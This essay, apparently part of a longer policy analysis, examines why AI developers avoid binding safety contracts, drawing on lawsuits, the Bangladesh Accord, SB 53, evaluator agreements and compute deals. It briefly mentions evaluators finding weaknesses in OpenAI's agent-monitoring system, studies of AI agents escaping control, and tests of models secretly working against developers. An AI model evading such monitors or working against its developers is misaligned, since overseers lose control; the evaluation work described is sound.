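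On 18 May 2026, the jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). He had missed a three-year deadline (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Under the verdict form, jurors who found the claims too late were not to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*). Musk said he would appeal, and other claims in the case, including antitrust claims, remained open.

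The case shows the risk of relying on friendly emails, but it provides little evidence of how a court would treat a signed contract between competitors. Musk owned a rival AI company when he sued, but he had received the alleged promises years earlier as a co-founder and donor. The court didn't have to interpret a safety limit or decide whether to stop a training run.

### The Claude subscription case

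In November 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco let customers proceed with a contract claim against Anthropic. The company had advertised its $100 and $200 monthly Claude Max subscriptions as offering "5x or 20x more usage" than a cheaper plan. The plaintiffs say that they received the advertised multiples in each five-hour session, but that weekly caps kept their total usage well below those multiples.

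Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found it plausible that customers would understand the multiples to apply over a month, NDTV reported. Anthropic argued that reasonable customers would think of individual sessions, and pointed to explanations elsewhere on its website. Tse said these were too far removed from the main sales pages to justify dismissing the case at this stage. He dismissed some claims, including one under California's unfair competition law, but let the plaintiffs try to prove breach of contract, deceptive advertising and negligent misrepresentation.

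Even "20x" was open to dispute, because the advertisement didn't make clear what period it covered. A limit on training compute could cause a similar dispute if the contract didn't specify whether it applied to one training run or to all the work on a model.

The subscribers have an easier case than Developer B would. They paid a known price for a service, so if a court finds they received half of what Anthropic promised, it can start by asking what half the service would have been worth. B would have paid A nothing, and would be asking a court either to put a value on its rival's broken promise to hold back or to order the rival to stop.

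## The view that developers could bind themselves through third parties

The Claude subscribers are suing Anthropic over a promise it made to its customers, and they can do so without any rival developer having signed an agreement. A developer could bind itself on safety in the same way, by signing a contract with an auditor, a government, a trade union or a standards body. Each of its competitors could sign a separate one. If this works, antitrust restrictions on agreements between rivals explain at most part of why developers haven't signed binding safety contracts.

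In the example of the five developers, a developer still loses 6 by restraining itself if it makes the promise to an outsider. But suppose the outsider offers each developer a benefit worth more than 6, such as a licence or a large government contract, and withdraws it after a breach. Every developer then does better by restraining itself, even if none of the others does. No developer needs a promise from a rival, and one that refuses to promise loses the benefit. An outsider with less to offer could still obtain promises that a developer loses less by keeping, such as a promise to undergo an audit at a loss of 1.

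### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands have made binding safety promises to outsiders. In March 2012, PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, agreed with unions and labour groups on a binding safety programme for its suppliers' factories in Bangladesh. The programme would take effect only once four companies had signed. The German retailer Tchibo signed that September, but no other company had joined by 24 April 2013, when Rana Plaza, a building that housed garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

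Within weeks, dozens of brands had signed a stronger agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined this agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which covered about 1,600 factories.

The Bangladesh Accord ran for five years. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out repairs by set deadlines and stop buying from any that refused. Brands also had to negotiate terms that let the factories afford the repairs, for example by paying higher prices or arranging a loan. They paid for the programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.

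Brands and unions held an equal number of seats on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. A party with a complaint took it to the committee first and could then appeal to binding arbitration. If the loser ignored the award, the winner could ask a court in the loser's home country to enforce it.

Gap, the American clothing company, objected to this part. It offered to sign if the only penalty for a violation was public expulsion, which would have made the agreement self-enforcing. The unions kept arbitration, so Gap did not sign. The theory predicts that some parties will refuse to join an agreement with stronger enforcement, as Gap did, but more than 200 brands accepted the stronger terms.

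In 2016, the unions used their right to arbitrate and brought claims against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers finish repairs on time and had not made the repairs financially feasible. The brands objected that the steering committee had never properly decided the dispute. In September 2017, the arbitrators let the claims proceed.

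Both brands then settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a union fund for supply-chain workers. The brands' names stayed confidential. Because of the settlements, the arbitrators never had to decide what "financially feasible" required, a phrase about as vague as some AI safety promises. The threat of a ruling still secured money for repairs, but the process took about 18 months, which would be slow for a dispute over a training run.

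By the end of the five years, the Bangladesh Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in its first inspections. But its engineers had not been inspecting boilers, and in July 2017 a boiler exploded at one of the covered factories and killed 13 people.

### Comparing the Accord with the Alliance

Gap, Walmart, Target and other North American companies set up their own programme in July 2013, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also lasted five years, inspected factories and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. Its members signed an agreement with one another, but no union was a party, so workers' representatives couldn't take a member to arbitration.

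When the Alliance closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Someone who thinks binding promises are unnecessary could cite this figure, which looks better than the Bangladesh Accord's 85%.

The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the companies chose which group to join. The Alliance also had fewer than half as many factories, and each group measured its own progress. Hundreds of factories supplied members of both, and the groups accepted each other's inspections, so a repair that one group demanded could also count for the other.

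The Alliance also knew that journalists and labour groups would compare it with the Bangladesh Accord, and its members might have done less if no binding agreement had existed. Comparing the two sets of results therefore can't show how much arbitration added. The Accord is still evidence that many competing companies will sign an enforceable safety agreement with an outsider soon after a disaster, while the public is watching.

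The brands' promises also restricted different things than a limit on pace would. A brand could sell as many clothes as it liked, and signatories to the Bangladesh Accord were even asked to keep up their orders for the first two years. An AI developer could accept inspections and repairs on similar terms, but a cap on training would restrict it much more.

### California's agreements with carmakers

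In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen made a deal with the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars by 3.7% a year from the 2022 to the 2026 models. The Trump administration was about to relax the national standards for these emissions and also wanted to end California's power to set its own. The existing federal rules called for somewhat faster cuts than the deal did, while the weaker rule that followed in March 2020 required about 1.5% a year.

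In return, California would accept cars that met the agreed standard, so each carmaker could build one fleet for the whole country and plan it years ahead, whichever side won the legal fight.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division wrote to the four companies in late August 2019 to ask whether they had made an agreement with one another as well as with California. An agreement with one another might have amounted to competitors jointly restricting what they sold. The companies' best defences were that they were dealing with a government, which antitrust law generally allows, and that federal antitrust law permits restraints that a state clearly chooses and actively supervises.

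The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case, so no court ruled on these defences. In June, John Elias, a lawyer from the division, told Congress that the division's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The department's internal ethics office had found nothing improper in how the inquiry began. Because the inquiry may have been political, it is poor evidence of what the law forbids, but it shows that a company can be investigated even when its contract is with a state.

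In August 2020, the deal became legally binding. Each carmaker signed its own contract with California, on largely the same terms, and Volvo joined the original four.

A later deal, the Clean Truck Partnership of July 2023, went worse. The leading truck makers and their trade association signed a single agreement with the same regulator. They promised to meet California's rules on zero-emission trucks even if the state lost the legal authority to impose them, and California relaxed some of its other requirements.

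The Federal Trade Commission investigated this deal as a possible agreement between competitors. It closed the case in August 2025 after four truck makers promised not to enforce the partnership or join anything similar. The four had just sued California to escape the deal, and California sued them for breach that October. In effect, a hostile federal government helped the companies abandon a promise they no longer wanted to keep. Andrew Ferguson, who now distrusts AI developers' requests for an exemption, oversaw the investigation as chairman.

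### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI made its safety promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. State attorneys general supervise charities, and these two could have sued to stop a charity from giving up its assets for too little. They agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, which Delaware set out in a Statement of No Objection and California in a memorandum of understanding.

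These documents require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own release standards. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. OpenAI also agreed to give the two officials advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

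These promises are closer to a contract than any of the four collective pledges, because each side gave something up. They also overcome the objection about shareholders' money, since the rule about safety decisions is part of the company's charter. The attorneys general, whose job is to protect the charity's purpose, don't have to show that they lost customers, as a rival would.

OpenAI mostly gave them a procedure, though. The committee may stop a release, but the documents don't set a level of risk at which it must. When the documents came out, everyone on the Foundation's board except the chair was also on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to bring the number of Foundation directors who weren't on both boards to at least two. If the committee reviewed a dangerous model and approved it, an attorney general would have trouble identifying a broken promise.

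OpenAI could also make this bargain only because it needed permission to restructure a charity. Google and Meta have no such need, so a government that wanted similar promises from them would have to offer a different benefit, such as access to public contracts, or pass a law.

### SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives legal force to promises that developers write themselves. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they test for and address catastrophic risks and how they protect model weights.

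A developer that breaks its published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so an engineer who sees a breach has a safer way to disclose it than leaking documents to a rival.

The developer can still change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that found a test inconvenient could therefore drop it, release its model the next day and explain the decision a month later. The law would have let Anthropic make its 2025 change to the insider threats covered by its security standard, as long as it published a justification.

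SB 53 therefore punishes a developer for secretly breaking a promise but not for openly withdrawing it. This fits the view that developers should be free to revise promises as they learn, but it does little to reassure a rival about what the developer will do next year. The penalty is also small. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably deters it more than the fine.

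The law also helps explain why developers keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies. The legal documents expose developers to a penalty, which gives them a reason to promise less there.

### What evaluators' contracts allow

Embedded evaluators could check many of these promises from inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, so Anthropic had no standard contract to copy. The announcement is vaguer about money than The American Conservative's account of it. It says Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest" at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, which is a forecast rather than a fee.

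The terms with METR are more definite. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

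Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations of particular questions | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

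METR's independence had to be negotiated. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks, but confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before. One existing contract that Reuters saw barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter asking for minimum conditions, including protection from retaliation.

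OpenAI has described general principles but given less detail about its embedded evaluators. It told Reuters that it doesn't seek to approve the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. It has also given outsiders access for shorter projects. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new ones.

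METR's contract lets it inform the public, but CNA's account of the terms mentions no power to stop a training run or delay a release. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team is under binding agreements. Anthropic has not said whether METR could sue if it lost its access early. If METR couldn't, its main remedy would be to leave and say why, so the arrangement would still depend partly on Anthropic's wish to avoid embarrassment.

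Developers could use the same access to support a stronger contract. If Anthropic contracted with a safety nonprofit to hold back any model that failed an agreed test, METR could certify a failure, giving the nonprofit the proof it would need in court.

METR has already worked with several competitors at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on negotiating the agreements behind that project. These four leading developers let METR examine them months before anyone proposed an antitrust waiver for pacing, so neither antitrust law nor fear for trade secrets prevented contracts of this limited kind.

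### How FINRA binds brokers

A standards body can go further than an evaluator by writing rules and punishing members that break them. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how FINRA works and proposes a version for AI.

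Firms that sell securities to the public must in practice join FINRA, because federal law requires them to join a registered association and FINRA is the only one available. It has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees provide most of its budget of about $1.3 billion. Members agree to follow FINRA's rules, including any it adopts later. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve major rule changes and can reverse minor ones.

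The rules also give rights to people who never negotiated them. Under FINRA's Rule 12200, a customer with a complaint about a broker's business can demand arbitration even if the two never signed an arbitration clause, because the broker accepted the duty to arbitrate when it joined FINRA.

FINRA can fine a member, suspend it or expel it. The member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The threat of expulsion makes the other penalties effective, as Fiero v. FINRA (2011) shows. FINRA's predecessor had expelled a small brokerage and fined the firm and its owner $1 million. The owner, who had left the industry, didn't pay, and a federal appeals court held that FINRA had no authority to sue for the money. Brokers who want to stay in business normally pay their fines, because federal law lets FINRA shut them out of the industry if they don't.

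Thomas wants Congress to create the same arrangement for frontier developers, with perhaps a dozen members. A developer that released a model without the required tests could face a fine, a suspension of the model or, in extreme cases, a ban. He argues that compulsory membership would stop developers from racing to cut corners, because no company could gain an advantage by staying out. It would also bind developers that would refuse to sign a contract.

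He also thinks incumbents would have less chance than in finance to use the rules against newcomers, since frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train. Smaller developers such as Cohere would probably disagree. With so few members, each would have far more influence over its regulator than a typical broker has over FINRA. Thomas would counter this with independent directors and an agency willing to overrule the board.

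### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body modeled on FINRA but without FINRA's legal backing. In July, Demis Hassabis called for an American organization, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that month that the Trump administration was considering something similar. OpenAI confirmed the companies' joint work in September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the work grew out of Hassabis's proposal.

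The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they were going ahead alone and hoped to launch a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body's enforcement powers remain unsettled.

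It is therefore unknown whether the Standards Authority's rules would bind anyone. The founders could make them binding by having each member sign a contract to follow the rules, pay fines and accept arbitration, much as members of a sports league do. But a developer could refuse to join, or resign and go on selling its models, whereas a broker that FINRA expels has to close. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, so Meta may well stay out.

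A private body can discourage members from leaving, even without a statute, if they need something that depends on membership. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The industry's mutual insurer requires the companies it covers to belong to the Institute. AI developers have no such insurer, but large customers could buy only from members of the Standards Authority.

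That kind of pressure raises the antitrust problem again. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange had ordered its members, without giving a reason, to cut their private telephone lines to two nonmember firms in Texas. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable under the Sherman Act. Federal law allowed the exchange to regulate its members, but the SEC had no power to review this decision. A standards body without government oversight would have even less protection from antitrust liability if it told members or customers not to deal with an outsider.

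Other critics think even a well-run private body would do too little. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, allows self-regulatory organizations a narrow role but says they can't replace public oversight.

### When separate contracts count as one agreement

A court may find that developers have agreed with one another even if each signs separately with the same outsider. The shared-auditor version of pausing has this weakness. In a similar case, Toys "R" Us v. FTC (2000), the retailer made separate deals with leading toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The toy makers didn't want to give up those sales unless their competitors did too, and the retailer passed assurances from one to another. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had a horizontal agreement.

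The important evidence was that each company's promise depended on the others'. This is a problem for developers because an entry threshold, which protects each of them from restraining itself alone, also makes five separate contracts look like one pact. A developer can safely drop the threshold only if the third party gives it enough to make restraining itself alone worthwhile.

Audits and incident reports burden a developer so little that it can promise them without any such condition, as Anthropic did when it committed to embedded evaluators. The outsider would need to offer a great deal to get a developer to limit its pace, so it would probably have to be a government. A government also provides better antitrust defences than a private auditor does, although the truck makers' experience shows that one government's encouragement may not protect a company from another government.

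Evaluators can lower the risk by keeping each developer's information separate. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Their aim is to protect trade secrets, but these restrictions would also make it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the evaluator was passing messages between competitors.

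### When the third party gives way

A promise to a third party binds a developer only as long as the third party refuses to change it. A developer that wanted to drop a safeguard would have to persuade its auditor, who might depend on it for income. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluations and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

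Developers can put pressure on an evaluator through access as well as money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it hard for any one developer to buy its agreement, but it still needs access. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An evaluator would have the same worry if a developer asked it to waive a safeguard.

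Governments can also stop holding developers to their promises. A new attorney general might not care about the promises OpenAI made, or might waive them in exchange for jobs in the state. The unions in Bangladesh had a stronger reason to enforce their agreement, because they represented people who worked in the factories.

Developers could make a promise harder to weaken by requiring two outsiders with different interests, such as a safety nonprofit and a state regulator, to approve any change. They could also agree to publish any change at least 60 days before it takes effect, which would give employees, customers and legislators time to object. SB 53, by contrast, allows developers to make a change first and explain it up to 30 days later.

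## Which explanation the evidence favours

If one obstacle explains most of the lack of enforceable safety contracts, binding promises should appear where that obstacle is absent. A few cases come close to testing this, but other obstacles usually remain.

| Case | What is absent or weak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety policy | Antitrust risk | The developer can revise it |
| OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators | Antitrust risk | Signed, but they cover access and reporting |
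| Anthropic's contracts for computing power | Benefits that go mostly to outsiders | Mostly binding, some for many years |
| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft | Benefits that go mostly to outsiders | Binding, even on a vague capability threshold, until both agreed to drop it |
| Anthropic and OpenAI as public benefit corporations | A duty to put shareholders first | No known safety contract with each other |
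| A draft contract between them to test each other's models | Limits on output, and terms that a court would struggle to judge | Reached the lawyers, then reportedly abandoned |

### Promises that involve no rival

Section 1 of the Sherman Act restricts agreements between companies, so it doesn't stop a developer from making promises about its own conduct. But Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their own safety policies revisable. If antitrust risk were the only obstacle, we would expect at least one developer to have signed a contract, perhaps with a safety nonprofit, that made parts of its policy hard to withdraw.

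Developers do sign milder contracts with outsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see unfinished models, source code and training data. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

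OpenAI said this work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, so a voluntary pledge led to signed agreements within about two months. California had also just sued the company over its safety record, which may have prompted it to act faster. ITPro does not mention any duty to withhold a model that performs badly.

Antitrust law therefore can't explain why developers leave themselves free to revise promises about their own conduct. They might still bind themselves if their rivals were bound too, because restraining themselves alone would leave them much worse off. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's prospectus for investors as taking this position. On that reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will limit the pace of frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

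The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called again for tighter rules on 30 November. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that they pointed to their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. The companies have evidently accepted some restraint alone when they could decide how long it lasted, but they want lasting restraint to come from rules that bind everyone. A company that cared only about its own freedom would have little reason to ask for such rules, unless it expected them to be weak or to hurt smaller rivals more.

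Some direct testimony also suggests that antitrust matters. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for limited cooperation. But the article's writers work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill, so they have an interest in the claim. Employees who hear that the lawyers said no also can't tell whether the executives would otherwise have agreed to cooperate.

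The bill would provide a better test, because it would lower the antitrust risk of a pacing contract. Bloomberg reported in September that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. If Congress passes it, antitrust law will look like a major obstacle if developers sign a pacing contract within months, and a minor one if they still haven't after a year or two. The test wouldn't be perfect, because developers would still have to prove their good faith if sued, and a reluctant company could give that risk as its reason for not signing.

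### Contracts for computing power

AI developers do not avoid rigid promises in general, since they make them when they buy computing power. Anthropic has signed contracts that oblige it to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver. These minimums total $276.2 billion, nearly eight times the $35 billion that Anthropic took in during the year to September 2026.

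Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments are higher and vary a lot, partly because the company redacted the overall figure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares estimates from Reuters and MarketWatch. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential draft, put the total at $518 billion or more over a decade. Anthropic either can't cancel about 80% of that or must pay it regardless of use. MarketWatch arrived at up to $807 billion by including potential spending on looser terms. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* relays Fortune's count of $417 billion in agreements lasting one to 20 years, plus $125 billion to $150 billion in reserved capacity.

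Anthropic made these promises without knowing what it will earn. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in mid-2026. Its customers "can walk at any time" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

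A defender of flexible safety policies could reply that computing power is a safer bet than an untested safeguard. In the earlier example, the freedom to drop a safeguard was worth 4.8 because the safeguard had a 40% chance of proving useless. If the chance is only 2%, that freedom is worth 0.24, and a binding promise gives up almost nothing. This reply is fair for untested safeguards, but not for a measure that is as safe a bet as reporting incidents.

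Developers can also write contracts that bind for a shorter time. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, the owner of a rival AI developer, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. A safety contract with the same clause would bind each developer for only three months at a time, but none of the four collective pledges binds them even that long.

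### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft made a binding contract depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under earlier versions of their agreement, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI. This gave the board a strong reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft an equally strong reason to object.

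In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. If the panel confirmed the claim, OpenAI could stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft. This threshold was at least as vague as the capability level X in the sample safety clause. Anyone who argues that developers can't write contracts around vague capability thresholds has to explain why these two companies did so with billions of dollars at stake.

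The panel never had to rule, because OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the arrangement on 27 April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* explains that Microsoft now has a licence until 2032 and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, however capable the models become. *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, says Microsoft no longer has to depend on a definition that is abstract and hard to prove. The change gives the sceptics some support, because the companies chose to replace an expert judgment with dates and a cap.

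But the renegotiation seems to have started over where OpenAI could sell its products, rather than over doubts about the panel. The Information reported that OpenAI wanted to sell them through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft thought this might break their contract. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly settled the changes themselves over a few weeks. OpenAI got the right to sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models.

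OpenAI and Microsoft revised a binding contract quickly when both wanted to. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft could ask for something in return. A developer can revise its own non-binding safety pledge without having to negotiate with another party.

### Who gains and who insists

The benefits of a contract for computing power go to the companies that sign it. Anthropic gets chips it needs, and Amazon gets paid. Amazon also has good reason to insist on a firm promise, because it has to build data centres before Anthropic uses them and would have to cover the expense itself if Anthropic could leave without paying. In the example of the five developers, by contrast, a developer that shows restraint gives up 10 and produces benefits of 20, but 16 of those go to the other four.

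Bad relations between rivals don't explain the reliance on non-binding pledges either. In August 2026, OpenAI planned to stop supplying models to Grok Build, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Musk had also spent years suing OpenAI. Yet in early December OpenAI agreed to keep supplying the models, under a new contract with stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. OpenAI also sells its models through Google's cloud, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal* describes. Rivals can evidently restrict each other's conduct by contract when the restriction protects something one of them owns.

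When developers accepted firm obligations, the other party usually controlled something the developers needed. Cloud companies had chips, Microsoft had money and computing power, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have fought OpenAI's restructuring. The unions in Bangladesh had similar leverage after Rana Plaza, when brands needed to show the public that they were acting. Nobody with that much leverage has yet demanded that a developer sign a binding limit on its models.

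This missing demand is probably the best single explanation for the lighter promises, such as audits and incident reports, where antitrust risk is low and a court could judge the terms. It combines with the wish to stay free, because a company rarely gives up its freedom unless someone asks it to and offers something in return. To separate the two explanations, suppose a large customer offered a higher price to any developer that signed an enforceable promise to report incidents within 30 days. Acceptance would show that a lack of demand was the main obstacle, while refusing the extra money to avoid such a light duty would show that the wish to stay free was stronger than it appears.

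### Public benefit corporations and ordinary ones

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two public benefit corporations, have promised somewhat more than most of their rivals. Both signed the Paris declaration, while Google and Meta did not, and both have given evaluators unusually broad access. But Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, also signed the declaration, and Google and Meta let METR assess the risks from AI agents inside their companies in early 2026. None of these developers has publicly signed a binding limit on the pace of AI development.

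Two companies are too few to show what effect legal form has. The founders of both said from the start that they wanted to make AI safe, so the companies might have made the same promises if they had been ordinary corporations. And in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause despite its legal form.

Shareholder votes pose little threat to Anthropic's directors. The founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi reports, and a separate class of shares lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors. If shareholder pressure kept boards from signing safety contracts, Anthropic's board should have felt less of it than most.

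A stock market listing could change this by lowering the stake shareholders need to sue over the board's decisions. At the $965 billion valuation InterCapital gives for Anthropic, the threshold would fall from $19.3 billion worth of shares to $2 million. If Anthropic's promises weakened noticeably after a listing while its rivals' stayed the same, directors' duties would look more important than they do now.

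### The testing contract that OpenAI and Anthropic dropped

Developers have tried to write at least one binding safety contract. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had nearly reached an agreement. They and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding deal earlier in the year, according to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have tested the other's models for weaknesses and possible dangers. The deal would have covered only models already on sale, and each side would have promised not to keep the other's data.

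*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contracting stage before the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as ongoing, but the word "neared" in The Information's headline fits Ehsan's account better.

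Most of the proposed explanations for the lack of contracts apply only weakly here. Testing a model that is already on sale doesn't limit output, so the antitrust risk was modest. Both companies are public benefit corporations. An arbitrator could easily tell whether a company had refused access, although it would be harder to prove that one had secretly kept data. The lawyers' involvement shows that the companies were willing to consider a binding safety contract. The contract still fell through, which suggests that removing those obstacles isn't enough.

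Ehsan offers two guesses about what went wrong. The first is that a rival would learn trade secrets or use the answers to train its own models. This is less convincing for models already on sale, since any paying customer can question them, and the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to address that risk. The second is liability. If a rival warned a developer in writing about a danger and the developer released the model anyway, anyone the model later harmed could use the warning in court. Musk, who has proposed similar tests, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

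OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some of that risk in 2025, when they tested each other's models and published the results. But each could have stopped at any time. A binding contract would have required the warnings to continue even after they became embarrassing, which gives a company a reason to prefer informal tests. This is speculation until someone involved explains why the deal ended.

There is no public sign of a similar attempt to limit pace. No developer appears to have disclosed a draft pacing contract or said it had considered and rejected one. News coverage up to early December appears to contain no report of a frontier developer asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. A request could still be pending, because the department normally publishes one only when it replies.

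Koenig reported that the companies asked for a broad exemption instead. They may have done so because they had no specific contract to submit, or because their lawyers expected the department to object to any limit on pace, in which case asking for a letter would only have produced a public refusal.

The subscribers suing in Buist v. Anthropic might find out which explanation is right. If the judge lets their case proceed, they can demand internal documents about any agreement to slow down, and possibly about the abandoned testing contract. The companies could withhold most of their lawyers' advice as privileged, but not ordinary emails in which executives discussed whether they wanted to be bound.
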